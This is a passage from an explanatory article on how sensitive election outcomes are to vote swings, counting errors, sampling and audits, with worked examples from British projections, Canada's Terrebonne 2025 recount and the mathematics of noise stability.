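| More in Common, July | 21% | 110 | 27% | 293 | 96 |
| More in Common, September | 26% | 250 | 24% | 147 | 125 |
| Electoral Calculus, September | 25% | 288 | 22% | 84 | 165 |
| Electoral Calculus, October | 28% | 353 | 21% | 81 | 90 |

Between More in Common's two projections, Labour gained five points and Reform lost three. That four-point swing turned a Reform lead of 183 seats into a Labour lead of 103. In Electoral Calculus's figures, three more points gave Labour 65 more seats and a majority.

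In September, according to More in Common, a two-point swing from Labour to Reform would have made Reform the largest party again, and a three-point swing the other way would have given Labour a majority. Reform would have needed to take 52 seats directly from Labour to move ahead, or fewer if Labour also lost seats to other parties. Since a two-point swing overturns margins of less than four points, dozens of Labour's projected seats must have been that close. The projected margin was under five points in 302 of the 631 seats and under one point in 82. The average margin was 7.8 points, less than half the 2024 average of 16.2.

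The number of flips in the same country fell from 145 in 2024 to 52 in a projection two years later. The October projection reversed most of that fall, with Labour 263 seats ahead of the Conservatives. *Labour set for a comfortable majority if general election were held today* (Mahmood, 2026) reports a further projection by the same firm, based on November's polls, with Labour on 346 seats, the Conservatives on 141 and Reform on 61. Labour's vote share was still 28%, but the Conservatives had 51 more seats than in October.

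It is unclear whether the Conservatives or Reform would be Labour's main rival. In September, YouGov put the Conservatives second, with 130 seats to Reform's 123, while More in Common put Reform second. By early November, the Conservatives averaged 22% in the polls and Reform 21%, according to Kellner's *Would Andy Burnham win an early election?* (2026). He points out that this even split helps Labour hold seats that a united right would take.

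A swing between Labour and the Conservatives used to describe most of the country fairly well. *Who's in Second Place?* (2026), by the polling company Survation, finds that these were the top two parties in 82% of seats in 2017 and almost half in 2024, and estimates that the figure would now be 10%.

A party can lose first place without losing any voters if its main rival wins voters back from a smaller party. Survation's *First Past the Post, but only just* (2026) put Reform ahead of Labour by 227 seats to 197 in July. Survation then recalculated the result as if everyone who had voted Labour in 2024 but now preferred the Greens had returned to Labour. With Reform's vote unchanged, this changed the winner in 30 seats and put Labour ahead by 225 to 210.

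### Uneven swings

Taken literally, a uniform swing can produce impossible results. If a party falls from 40% to 30% nationally, it would lose ten points in every district, even where it had only eight. A proportional swing avoids this by cutting the party's vote by the same fraction everywhere, here a quarter. Its vote falls from 8% to 6% in a weak district and from 60% to 45% in a strong one, where a uniform swing would leave it with 50%. The party loses the most points in its strongest districts, so rivals could win more of its safe seats.

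Something like this seems to have happened to the Conservatives in 2024. Labour won so many seats with such a low share of the vote that the political scientist Chris Hanretty concluded the swing away from the Conservatives was proportional rather than uniform. The last forecasts he had worked on gave Labour too many seats, 470 or more, and he attributes this to errors in their national vote shares.

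Swings in individual districts can depart much further from the average. The Conservatives won South West Norfolk by 50.3 points in 2019, and Labour won it by 1.4 points in 2024, a swing of about 26 points. With the national swing of about 11 points, the Conservatives would have kept it by 28. Their candidate was Liz Truss, whose few weeks as prime minister in 2022 had ended badly, and a national average does not reflect such differences between candidates.

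Regional differences in swing can change the national forecast. Before one British general election, researchers at LSE used the same polls in two models. The Conservatives had a 98% chance of winning fewer than 295 seats in the model with a uniform national swing, but a 32% chance in the model with a separate swing for each region. Opinion polls cannot show which of two such models is right if both fit the same national figures.

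A single swing and a single seats-votes curve can't describe a contest among several parties. Methods designed for two parties treat both parties' seats as equally responsive to changes in votes, and they have to ignore other parties or merge them into blocs. Linzer's *The Relationship between Seats and Votes in Multiparty Systems* estimates a separate curve for each party from the results of a single election. Linzer fits a statistical model to how the parties' votes vary together across districts and uses it to simulate thousands of elections. He then compares a party's average seats in the simulations where its vote was about a point above the real one with its average in those where it was about a point below.

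His main example is Canada in 1979, when the Liberals won 40% of both the vote and the seats, while the Progressive Conservatives won 36% of the vote and 48% of the seats. An extra percentage point of the vote would have given either party about another 2% of the 282 seats, or five to six seats. It would have given Social Credit, a small party with all its seats in Quebec, only another 0.7%. When the Liberals gained a point of the vote in the simulations, the Progressive Conservatives lost 0.8 points on average, though they could plausibly lose two or gain one.

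These figures suggest that the Liberals needed a little over two more points to reach first place, since each point they gained would have cut the Conservatives' lead of about 22 seats by roughly ten. They gained 4.4 points the following year and won. But even with a party's national vote held fixed, Linzer's 95% interval for its seats extended about ten seats either way, nearly half the Conservatives' lead.

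Part of that uncertainty is inherent in the voting method. Aybas, Celebi and Dutt (2026), in *Representation in District-Based Elections*, study a family of two-party voting rules that runs from first-past-the-post to proportional representation. They prove that only the proportional rule always gives the same number of seats for the same total vote. Under first-past-the-post, seats can change hands even when neither party gains or loses a vote overall. Four districts with 100 voters each are enough to show it:

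| District | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 66 | 34 |
| 2 | 49 | 51 | 51 | 49 |
| 3 | 49 | 51 | 51 | 49 |
| 4 | 32 | 68 | 32 | 68 |
| All votes | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Seats | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Party A loses four voters in the first district and gains two each in the second and third. The largest party changes even though the national swing is zero.

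Tactical voting, in which people abandon their favourite party to keep another one out, can also change seat totals a lot while vote shares barely move. Electoral Calculus made its September projection both with and without it. With tactical voting, Reform fell from 127 seats to 84 even though its vote share rose from 21% to 22%, because votes shifted in the places where this would hurt Reform most. Labour rose from 261 seats to 288 with one extra percentage point of the vote.

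One way to allow for all this is to add a random local deviation to the national swing in each district, and Kenny and colleagues use a version of this method. Each district then has a probability of changing hands instead of a sharp cutoff. Suppose the national swing against a party is two points and the local deviations have a standard deviation of three. Under a uniform swing, the party would hold a district it had led by ten points and lose one it had led by two. With local deviations, it has about a 16% chance of losing the first and a 37% chance of holding the second. The expected number of flips is the sum of every district's chance of flipping, so a large group of moderately safe seats can matter as much as a few very close ones.

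Letting districts deviate from the uniform swing requires somebody to decide how large the deviations are and whether neighbouring districts move together. DeFord and colleagues object that such choices would be hard to make authoritatively when the result has legal consequences. That is one reason the plain uniform swing is still used. In 2018 Missouri's voters wrote it into their state constitution as a test of new district maps, with swings of one to five points in each direction, though they removed part of that reform two years later. DeFord and colleagues also object to the uniform swing, because a vote can shift by a given amount in many ways and a uniform swing represents only one of them.

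## Random errors in individual ballots

Random ballot errors, like those made by a careless counter or a slightly faulty voting machine, can favour any party, whereas a uniform swing moves votes in one direction. Mathematicians can calculate exactly how often such errors change the winner in a simplified electorate, but real electorates differ from it in important ways.

### Voters who toss coins

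The standard model has two candidates, and each voter chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. A machine then records each ballot for the wrong candidate with probability *e*, independently of the other ballots. Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, uses an error rate of 1% as his example. The noise stability of a voting rule is the probability that the cast and recorded votes produce the same winner, minus the probability that they produce different winners. It is 1 if errors never change the winner, and 0 if the recorded winner is unrelated to the intended one.

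Under majority rule, let *X* be A's lead in the votes as cast and *Y* its lead in the votes as recorded. With many voters, both follow a bell curve centred on zero, and their correlation is *r* = 1 − 2*e*. The winner changes when *X* and *Y* have opposite signs.

If both leads are rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, *Y* equals *rX* + √(1 − *r*²)*Z*, where *Z* follows the same bell curve independently of *X*. Take *X* and *Z* as the coordinates of a point on a plane. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The line where *X* is zero and the line where *Y* is zero cross at an angle of arccos(*r*), and the winner changes if the point lies in either of the two wedges between them. The wedges cover 2 arccos(*r*) of the full circle of 2π, so the probability of a changed winner is

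arccos(*r*)/π.

At an error rate of 1%, *r* is 0.98 and the angle is about 11.5 degrees. Dividing by 180 gives a probability of 6.4%.

The number of voters does not appear in the formula. With a hundred times as many coin-toss voters, the typical lead and the typical net effect of the errors are both ten times as large.

For small *e*, the probability is close to (2/π)√*e*. Making errors a hundred times rarer therefore makes a changed result only ten times rarer.

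### Why majority rule is hard to beat

*Three Puzzles on Mathematics, Computation, and Games* (Kalai, 2018) describes a 1999 result by Kalai, Itai Benjamini and Oded Schramm on which voting rules can withstand a 1% rate of counting errors. They found that every rule that is stable against such errors is close to a weighted majority, in which some votes may count for more than others.

Mossel, Ryan O'Donnell and Krzysztof Oleszkiewicz later proved that the ordinary majority is the most stable of all, under these assumptions:

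- Voters choose between two candidates by independent, fair coin tosses.
- Errors hit ballots independently, each with a probability below one half.
- The rule is balanced, so each candidate is equally likely to win.
- Every voter has little influence, which means that one voter's ballot is very unlikely to decide the result when everyone else votes at random.

No rule that meets these conditions can reduce the probability of a changed winner much below arccos(*r*)/π. Any possible improvement on this value approaches zero as the largest influence of any voter does. Under majority rule with a hundred million voters, each voter's influence is about one in ten thousand.

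The theorem would be false without the last two conditions. A rule that always elects A is perfectly stable, but it isn't balanced. A dictatorship, in which only one person's ballot counts, is balanced. A 1% error rate changes its result only 1% of the time, compared with 6.4% for majority rule. Mossel shows that dictatorships are the most stable balanced rules, so the theorem has to exclude them by limiting each voter's influence.

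Majority rule also does best against somebody who chooses which ballots to change. *Designing Stable Elections* (Heilman, 2021) proves that, among balanced rules, majority rule minimizes the number of vote combinations in which a given number of changed ballots could alter the result. This proof doesn't require a limit on each voter's influence. So with two candidates, a single national count is the most robust balanced rule against chosen changes, and also against random ones if dictatorships and similar rules are excluded.

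### The effect of districts

In a parliamentary election, votes decide who wins each district, and the districts decide which party is largest. Suppose there are many districts of equal size, each with many coin-toss voters, and the party with more districts wins. Random errors change the winner of each district with probability arccos(*r*)/π, the same formula as for a single national vote. The districts then behave like a smaller electorate of coin-toss voters with a much higher error rate. At *e* = 1%, that rate is 6.4%, and applying the formula again with this higher rate gives a 16% chance that the largest party changes.

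| Ballots misrecorded | Winner changes, one national count | Largest party changes, many districts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% |
| 1% | 6.4% | 16% |
| 10% | 20% | 30% |

For small *e*, the last column is close to 0.51 times the fourth root of *e*. Making errors a hundred times rarer therefore divides the risk by only about three, compared with ten for a national count. Adding a third stage, in which districts decide each region's result and regions decide the winner, would raise the 16% to 26%.

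The fourth-root law assumes that errors flip several districts. If errors are so rare that they almost never flip more than one, the risk also depends on the number of districts, *k*. Let *p* be the chance that a given district flips, which is also the chance that a national count would change. One flipped district changes the largest party only if the others are evenly divided, which happens with probability about √(2/(π*k*)). Any of the *k* districts could flip, so the total risk is about *kp*√(2/(π*k*)), or *p*√(2*k*/π). The district method is therefore about √(2*k*/π) times as likely as a national majority to give a different result.

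Heilman applies this to the American Electoral College, which chooses the president mainly through separate state contests. With 51 equal districts, the ratio is 5.7. In simulations using the states' actual sizes, it was still more than 4.

Heilman gives the ratio of 5.7 for *e* smaller than 1/*k*, but this condition is too loose. At *e* = 1%, a ratio of 5.7 would imply a 36% chance of a changed result, but the formula for many districts gives at most 16%, and the true ratio is about 2.5. For the ratio to be close to 5.7, *e* has to be well below 1/*k*², which is about 0.04% for 51 districts. For the 650 seats of the House of Commons, the ratio would be about 20, but only if errors affected far fewer than two or three ballots in a million. At any likely error rate, the fourth-root law is more accurate for a parliament of that size.

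### More than two candidates

Published figures for noise can differ by a large factor because researchers define an error in two ways. Some reverse the vote, as above. Others replace it with a random choice among all the candidates, which may be the original one. With two candidates, half of the redrawn ballots are unchanged, so redrawing 1% of ballots is the same as reversing 0.5%. For this reason, *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (Heilman, 2022) gives majority rule a 4.5% chance of a changed winner at a "corruption probability" of 1%, and 6.4% only at 2%.

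In Heilman's simulations, where voters again choose at random, redrawing 1% of ballots changed the plurality winner 6.6% of the time with three candidates and 7.8% with four. Under instant-runoff voting, which Australia uses, the figures were 7.8% and 10.3%.

Plurality may well be the most stable rule for three or more candidates, but nobody has proved this in general. Subhash Khot, Guy Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell conjectured it in 2004, for elections in which every candidate is equally likely to win and every voter has little influence. Proofs so far cover only some values of *r*, which in the redrawing model is the share of ballots that errors leave alone:

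- *r* just above zero, for three candidates, in *Three Candidate Plurality is Stablest for Small Correlations* (2020).
- *r* up to 1/10, for three candidates, in *Three Candidate Plurality is Stablest for Correlations at most 1/10* (2023).
- *r* up to 2/5, for three candidates, in *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT*, by Heilman (2026).

Even the last of these applies only when errors redraw at least 60% of the ballots, which doesn't happen in any real count. As the error rate approaches zero, the three-candidate problem becomes a question about the shape of double soap bubbles in a space weighted by a bell curve, which mathematicians have solved. The problem is still open for error rates in between, including a realistic rate of 1%. In October 2026, Heilman's *On the Propeller Conjecture* described the cases with four or more candidates as open too.

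The conjecture is false if the candidates have unequal chances of winning, so even a full proof would not apply to a safe seat.

### Real districts

Kalai calls the assumption of coin-toss voters "far from realistic", and real margins are usually much wider than it implies. In a district with 45,000 ballots, about the number in a British constituency, coin-toss voting would give the margin a standard deviation of √45,000, or 212 votes. About 97% of such districts would have a margin under 1%. In Britain's 2017 election, 31 of the 650 seats had margins that small.

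Now suppose that the winner of such a district leads the only other candidate by *M* votes and that the machine misrecords 1% of ballots at random. About 450 ballots will be wrong, and each one changes the margin by two votes. Most of these errors cancel out. The winner has slightly more ballots to lose than the opponent, so on average the margin shrinks by 2*eM*, or 2%. Around that average, the recorded margin has a standard deviation of

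2√(45,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 42 votes.

| Winner's true margin | Chance that errors change the winner |
|---|---|
| 10 votes | 41% |
| 50 votes | 12% |
| 100 votes | 1% |
| 200 votes | about 2 in a million |
| 450 votes (1%) | practically none |

Random errors could change the winner only in the very closest seats. If the margins in the 31 close seats of 2017 had been spread evenly between 0 and 450 votes, a 1% error rate would have changed the winner in about one of them on average. The Conservatives would have had to lose 28 seats directly to Labour to lose their lead, and errors that favour neither party would have given the Conservatives seats about as often as they took seats away.

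Even a narrow seat lead can be safe from this kind of error. The Republicans' five-seat lead in the 2024 US House election had a ballot margin of only 3,657, so changing that many well-chosen ballots could have made the Democrats the largest party. An average House district had about 340,000 ballots. If 1% of them were misrecorded at random, the standard deviation of the margin would be about 116 votes. The closest Republican win was by 799 votes, more than six standard deviations, and the Democrats needed two more seats with much larger margins. Random errors at this rate, nearly 1.5 million nationwide, would therefore have had practically no chance of changing the largest party.

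Canada's 2025 election is similar. The Liberals would have had to lose 13 seats to lose their sole lead. They could easily have lost Terrebonne to random errors, and perhaps Milton East—Halton Hills South, but their next closest win was by 522 votes, which is more than ten standard deviations in a district of average size.

Independent errors can change who wins an election when the whole result depends on one very close count. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. Reversing 1% of those ballots at random would give the margin a standard deviation of about 480 votes and have roughly a one in seven chance of changing the winner. Such errors could also change the largest party in a parliament if the top two parties are within a seat or two of each other and the deciding seats are extremely close. To overturn a large seat lead,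 errors would have to change the winner in many districts in the same party's favor, which almost never happens when they are independent.

### Errors and opinions that move together

Shared errors can change the result much more easily than random ones. Suppose that a badly designed ballot paper sends 1% of A's votes to B in every district, and none the other way. In an evenly divided district of 45,000, that is 225 wrong ballots, half as many as before, but they change the margin by 450 votes, more than ten times the standard deviation from the random errors. Because this happens in every district, the effect is much like a uniform swing of half a point.

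The gap widens as districts grow, because the typical effect of independent errors rises with the square root of the number of ballots, while the effect of a shared shift rises in proportion to the number. In districts with 45,000 ballots each, a uniform swing of 0.05 percentage points moves every margin by 45 votes in the same direction. That is slightly more than one standard deviation of the random errors. A shift in opinion too small for most polls to detect can therefore matter more than a fairly inaccurate count.

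Voters also influence each other. In *Thoughts on Noise and Quantum Computation*, Kalai (2018) gives an example in which this influence makes an election very sensitive to one kind of noise and almost immune to another. He uses it as an analogy for errors in quantum computers. Voters live in many separate communities. Each voter starts with a leaning decided by a fair coin toss and can see how the rest of the community leans. If one candidate leads in a community by a margin that independent coin tosses would rarely produce, the voters there who leaned the other way switch to that candidate. The whole country then votes, and the majority wins.

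Few communities tip, but each one that does votes as a bloc. If there are 10,000 communities of 10,000 people, and about one in a hundred crosses the threshold, around 100 communities tip. The number that tip to A and the number that tip to B typically differ by about ten, which makes a difference of 100,000 votes. If everyone had followed their own coin toss, the national margin would typically have been about 10,000 votes.

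Such a large margin protects the result from random counting errors. In Kalai's example, as the communities become larger and more numerous, even misrecording 40% of the ballots at random is extremely unlikely to change the winner. But small random changes in people's original leanings can change it, because a community that only just crossed the threshold can easily fall back while another tips instead, perhaps towards the other candidate. As tipping becomes rarer, even a few such changes replace almost all of the communities that tip, so the new winner is almost independent of the old one.

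The effect is this strong only in the limit, and real neighbours do not usually vote as a bloc. But the example shows why a wide margin and an accurate count do not prove that a result was secure before polling day. The outcome would look extremely stable to anyone who examined only the ballots, because ballots do not record how voters influenced each other.

A more realistic estimate of fragility therefore needs a model of how votes move together. Kalai suggests comparing the coin-toss results with the forecasts of Nate Silver, an American election analyst who uses polls to simulate an election many times. Those forecasts include the chance of a recount, and Kalai treats that chance as essentially a measure of sensitivity to noise.

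## Checking or predicting the largest party from a sample of ballots

Pollsters and auditors try to work out who won from a small share of the ballots. How many ballots they need depends on the ballot margin. A few hundred are enough to recognise a landslide, but not a narrow win. Here *e* stands for the ballot margin as a share of all votes, not an error rate as it did earlier.

### One district

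Suppose two candidates run in a single district, and switching a fraction *e* of the ballots would change the winner. The winner then leads by 2*e* of the votes. In a random sample of *n* ballots, the lead varies around its true value with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*. With 1/*e*² ballots, the standard deviation is *e*, so the true lead is two standard deviations above zero, and the wrong candidate will be ahead in about 2% of such samples.

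A margin of 5% therefore requires a sample of about 400 ballots, and a margin of 0.2% requires 250,000. Halving the margin quadruples the sample. The size of the electorate hardly matters until the sample becomes a large part of it. In a national referendum, 250,000 ballots might be less than 1% of the total, but a British constituency has only about 45,000 ballots, so with a margin that small officials may as well count them all.

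According to *Sampling-Based Winner Prediction in District-Based Elections* (Dey, Kar and Sanyal, 2022), 3/*e*² × ln(2/*d*) ballots are always enough to keep the risk of a wrong answer below *d* when there are more than two candidates. At a 5% risk, that is about 11/*e*², or 2.8 million ballots for a margin of 0.2%. With two candidates, about 170,000 would be enough. The formula gives a much larger number because it has to cover every possible division of the votes, but with any method the number of ballots needed grows at least in proportion to 1/*e*².

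### Many districts

A random sample of the whole country's ballots gives an estimate of the national vote, which may not identify the largest party. In the seven-district example, it would put B first. Dey and colleagues instead sample in two stages:

1. Choose districts at random.
2. In each of them, choose voters at random and note which party leads.
3. Predict that the party leading in the most sampled districts is the largest.

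Sampling can work only if a large ballot margin guarantees a large seat lead. The paper's key lemma shows that if the ballot margin is at least a fraction *e* of all votes and there are *k* districts, the largest party leads every other party by at least *ek*/3 seats.

The reason is easiest to see when the districts have equal numbers of voters. Changing just over half of the votes in a district is enough to give it to any party. Removing a lead of *L* seats takes *L*/2 direct flips, and each costs at most about 1/(2*k*) of all the votes in the country. The ballot margin is therefore at most about *L*/(4*k*) of the votes, so a ballot margin of *e* requires a lead of about 4*ek* seats or more. In a parliament with 650 equal districts, a ballot margin of 0.2% is impossible unless the largest party leads by at least five seats. (The lemma itself gives only 0.4 of a seat here, because it also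 covers districts of very unequal size.)

The converse is false, because a party can have a large seat lead and a tiny ballot margin. Suppose there are 100 districts with 1,001 voters each. A wins 70 of them by 501 votes to 500, and B wins the other 30, so A leads by 40 seats. Switching one ballot in each of 20 of A's districts produces a tie at 50 seats each, so the ballot margin is 20 out of 100,100, or 0.02%.

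Because the seat lead is at least of order *ek*, the first stage needs a sample of order 1/*e*² districts. The second stage may get some very close districts wrong, but there cannot be enough of them to decide the election, because switching a few ballots would then change the largest party and the ballot margin would be smaller than *e*. So when districts have similar populations, the second stage only needs to be right about districts whose own margin is at least of order *e*. This takes about 1/*e*² voters in each sampled district, for a total of order 1/*e*⁴ voters.

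Unequal populations make this harder, because a margin that is wide in an average district may be a tiny share of the votes in a huge one. For two parties and an unknown margin, Dey and colleagues' method needs about 1/*e*⁴ voters in each sampled district with unequal populations, or 1/*e*⁶ altogether. At *e* = 0.2%, 1/*e*⁴ is 62.5 billion and 1/*e*⁶ is about 16 quadrillion.

### Down to 1/*e*²

In *Query-efficient winner prediction in district-based elections* (October 2026), De, Kar and Sanyal reduced the number of ballots that must be sampled to about 1/*e*² for districts of any size and any number of candidates. (Dey and De are different people, but Kar and Sanyal worked on both papers.) The older method allows for a narrow seat lead and narrow district margins at the same time, but the two cannot occur together when the ballot margin is *e*. If the largest party won only a few more districts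 than its rival, it must have won many of them comfortably, since otherwise changing a few ballots could flip enough districts to remove its lead.

Here are three two-party elections, all with equal districts and a ballot margin of 1%:

| Districts won by the largest party | Ballots needed to flip each of them | Districts to sample | Voters in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 50% | 2,500 | 4 | 10,000 |
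| 60% | 10% | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 2% | 4 | 2,500 | 10,000 |

The sample sizes leave out constants and logarithms. In all three cases, the older method would take 10,000 voters in each of 10,000 districts, or 100 million voters.

A pollster does not know in advance which row applies, so the new method tries a series of guesses, each about twice the last, and rejects any guess for which the sample shows no clear winner. It handles unequal populations by ignoring the few enormous districts, which cannot decide the result, and grouping the others by size. The method needs more voters from each larger district, but there are fewer of these districts to sample, so the two effects cancel out.

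Elections with more than two parties were the hardest to handle, because a party can then come first without winning half of the districts. De and colleagues compare the parties two at a time. They count the districts that one party holds securely, then the districts that the other either holds or could win if a few ballots changed. If the first number is larger, the first party is ahead. Extra candidates increase the number of ballots that must be sampled by only a logarithmic factor.

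The result is close to the best possible, since even a single district with two candidates needs on the order of 1/*e*² ballots. But it describes how the number of ballots grows as *e* shrinks, not how many are needed in practice. At *e* = 0.2% and a 5% risk of error, the explicit formulas in the older paper require about 370 million draws of a district (with repeats) and about 500 million votes in each draw. Even at *e* = 10%, they require about 150,000 draws and 124,000 votes in each. The new bound also has large constants and factors of log(1/*e*), each of which multiplies the sample by about six at *e* = 0.2%. One of the two cases in the proof applies only when there are more than 200,000 districts. In a real parliament, a pollster would sample in every district.

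So 250,000 is a rough guide to the number of ballots needed at *e* = 0.2%, not a recommended sample size. Halving the ballot margin roughly quadruples the sample needed, whereas the earlier bounds suggested it would grow 16 or 64 times.

Bias is a more serious problem for real polls than the constants. These calculations assume a fair random draw of voters, but in an exit poll some people refuse to answer, and they may vote differently from the rest. Dey and colleagues allow for a sample in which any group of voters may be over- or under-represented by up to *g*, as a share of the total. The required sample size then grows like 1/(*e* − *g*)⁴, so a bias half as large as the margin makes the sample 16 times as large. Their guarantee requires *g* to be much smaller than *e*. For a ballot margin of 0.2%, that means a bias well under 0.2 percentage points, which is far less than can be expected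 of opinion polls.

In Canada's 2025 election, the ballot margin for first place was 0.028% of the votes, so 1/*e*² is about 12.7 million, or two-thirds of all the ballots. For the 2024 US House election, 1/*e*² is 1.6 billion, eleven times the number of votes cast. A method that has to work for every election with margins like these saves little or nothing over a full count. Auditors can sample fewer ballots because they start with a reported winner and margin in every district.

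### Risk-limiting audits

In a risk-limiting audit, officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If they don't find that evidence, they count all the ballots by hand. The risk limit, often 5%, is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong winner, whether the error came from an accident, a software fault or fraud.

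Mohanty, Akinyokun and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Indian Elections*, give an example with 100,000 votes, in which Priya has 50,000, Shyam 30,000 and Ramith 20,000. To check Priya's win over Shyam, auditors start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 1.25 for each sampled ballot for Priya and by 0.75 for each one for Shyam, and stop when it reaches 20. If the two candidates had really tied, the multiplier would average 1, so the score would not grow on average and would have at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The auditors do the same for Priya and Ramith. They need at least 14 ballots, and 123 on average if the reported count is right.

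The number of ballots auditors must check in this kind of audit grows with the inverse square of the margin, as in a poll. It grows only with the inverse of the margin if auditors can compare each sampled paper ballot with the machine's record of that ballot. With two candidates and a ballot margin of 0.2%, auditors would check about 370,000 ballots on average without this comparison, and about 1,560 with it if they find no errors. India's voting machines do not keep a record of each ballot, but officials could get the same benefit by sorting the paper slips into piles by candidate and checking random slips from each pile.

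Confirming who won a parliament takes less work than confirming every seat. Joshua Kroll, Alex Halderman and Edward Felten showed this in 2014 with a method inspired by the US Electoral College; Mohanty and colleagues summarise the method. Auditors can accept weaker evidence in individual districts as long as the overall result is well supported. For example, if the result could be wrong only if two particular districts were both wrong, auditing each to a risk limit of 22% gives an overall risk of about 5% (0.22 × 0.22). Kroll and his co-authors use an optimisation program to find the district risk limits that require the least auditing while still giving enough confidence in the overall result. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, describes a similar method that compares how much confidence one more ballot would add in each state, so that auditors can concentrate where checking helps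 most.

Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic (2026), in *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities*, tested a similar idea on India's 2014 election. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) won 282 of the 543 seats, ten more than it needed for a majority, so the majority could be false only if at least 11 of those results were wrong. They give each seat a score like Priya's, multiply the 11 lowest scores together, and stop the audit when the product reaches 20. If the 11 scores are equal, each needs to reach only about 1.3.

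In their simulations, confirming every BJP seat took about 250 million ballots out of 282 million, because the closest seats needed nearly a full count. Confirming the majority typically took a few hundred thousand. Ignoring the BJP's ten closest seats and confirming all the others took about 5 million, so it is much better to combine weak evidence from close seats than to discard it. Auditors also need to avoid wasting effort on seats that the party did not really win. When the researchers made five of the reported results false, the strategy that concentrated most heavily on the weakest seats needed 3.8 million ballots, up from about 400,000. Strategies that learned to avoid such seats needed far fewer.

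Freestone and colleagues recommend auditing seat by seat when no party has a majority, because nobody knows which coalition needs confirming. But the largest party is known as soon as the count is over, and their method could be adapted to check it. In Canada, at least 13 district results had to be wrong for the Liberals to lose their sole lead over the Conservatives. Auditors would need to rule out 13 or more wrong results among the 199 districts that the Conservatives did not win. They could ignore the districts that the Conservatives won, because any wrong result there would mean that the Liberal lead was larger than reported.

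A party that suspects fraud may have the money to recount only some districts, so it must choose which. Elkind, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Elections by Recounting Ballots*, prove that the best choice is easy to calculate when every district counts equally, as in a parliament, but NP-hard to calculate when districts have different weights, as in the Electoral College.

### Terrebonne, 2025

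The Canadian district of Terrebonne, near Montreal, had three different results in the same election. On election night in April 2025, the Liberal candidate, Tatiana Auguste, led Nathalie Sinclair-Desgagné of the Bloc Québécois by 35 votes. When officials checked the totals, Sinclair-Desgagné was ahead by 44. A judicial recount then made Auguste the winner by one vote.

The first correction moved the margin by 79 votes. In an average-sized district of about 57,000 ballots, independent mistakes on one ballot in a thousand would typically move it by only about 15 votes, so mistakes in adding up or copying totals seem a more likely explanation than scattered misread ballots.

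One more ballot went uncounted because an election official had put the wrong postal code on return envelopes for about 40 postal voters. Lee (2026), in *The Supreme Court of Canada Annulled a Federal Election Riding Result*, explains that the official had typed the last three characters of his own postal code. He noticed the error more than three weeks before election day and corrected the labels he could still reach, but did not tell his supervisors or contact the voters. Some of the misaddressed envelopes arrived anyway, but the one that Emmanuelle Bossé, a Bloc supporter, posted 22 days before the election came back to her undelivered after election day. The Bloc argued that her vote would have made the result a tie.

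No audit of the paper ballots would have found this error, because Bossé's ballot was not among them. A risk-limiting audit is reliable only if a full hand count of the paper would show who really won, so officials first have to check that the paper is complete. The margin was also only one vote, so sampling could not have saved any work.

Sinclair-Desgagné asked for a new election under a law that covers irregularities affecting the result. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that Quebec's Superior Court refused because the judge thought the mistake had not damaged the integrity of the election. The Supreme Court of Canada annulled the result by six votes to three on 13 February 2026 and published its reasons in September in *Sinclair-Desgagné v. Canada (Chief Electoral Officer)* (2026).

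The judges disagreed about how serious an error has to be. Justice Mahmud Jamal wrote for the majority that even an honest mistake can undermine an election if it prevents people from voting, The Canadian Press (2026) reports. Elections Canada had caused this mistake and could have corrected it. The dissenting judges thought that a clerical mistake affecting one vote was too minor, and that such a low threshold would put "all election results at risk". The majority replied that the test remains strict. One lost ballot can affect the result only when the margin is about one vote, so few districts could meet that part of the test, though more could if dozens of ballots were lost.

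Auguste won the new election on 13 April 2026 with 48.4% of the vote to Sinclair-Desgagné's 46.8%, according to the Canadian radio station CJME (2026). Her lead on the night was 731 votes, although Wikiwand's *Tatiana Auguste* gives 668, perhaps after later checks. Voters chose again a year later, so the result does not show who would have won in 2025 if Bossé's ballot had arrived.

The dispute never threatened the Liberals' first place, since they led the Conservatives by 25 seats. Seek Your Sounds (2026) reports that they won all three by-elections held that day and secured a majority in parliament. By winning Terrebonne again, Auguste regained one of the 169 seats the party had won in 2025.

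## Random changes in the order in which parties finish

Random changes in the order in which parties finish don't depend on vote margins. Terrebonne, which the Liberals won by one vote, is therefore no more likely to change hands in this test than a seat they won by 20,000 votes with the same parties in the same order.

Boehmer and colleagues applied this test to parliaments by adapting a method for elections in which every voter ranks the candidates. National elections rarely collect full rankings, so the researchers treated each district as a single voter who ranks the parties in the order they finished there. In the seven-district example, D4 becomes a voter with the ranking A, C, B. A party's number of seats is then the number of these voters who rank it first, and the plurality winner is the largest party.

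### Swaps and the noise level

The swap distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of parties that they put in opposite orders. It is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbouring parties needed to turn one ranking into the other. Getting from A, B, C to C, B, A takes three swaps. With *m* parties, the distance is at most *m*(*m* − 1)/2.

The Mallows distribution, which Colin Mallows introduced in 1957, makes a random ranking less likely the further it is from the original. A ranking at distance *d* has weight φ^*d*, where φ is a number between 0 and 1. For a district that finished A, B, C, the possibilities are:

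| New order | Swaps | Weight | Probability if φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 38% |
| B, A, C | 1 | φ | 19% |
| A, C, B | 1 | φ | 19% |
| B, C, A | 2 | φ² | 10% |
| C, A, B | 2 | φ² | 10% |
| C, B, A | 3 | φ³ | 5% |

Only the party that finishes first wins the seat. Here A keeps the seat 57% of the time, B takes it 29% of the time and C 14%. A party's chance of winning is multiplied by φ for each place further down the original order, so with *m* parties the original winner keeps the seat with probability 1/(1 + φ + … + φ^(*m*−1)).

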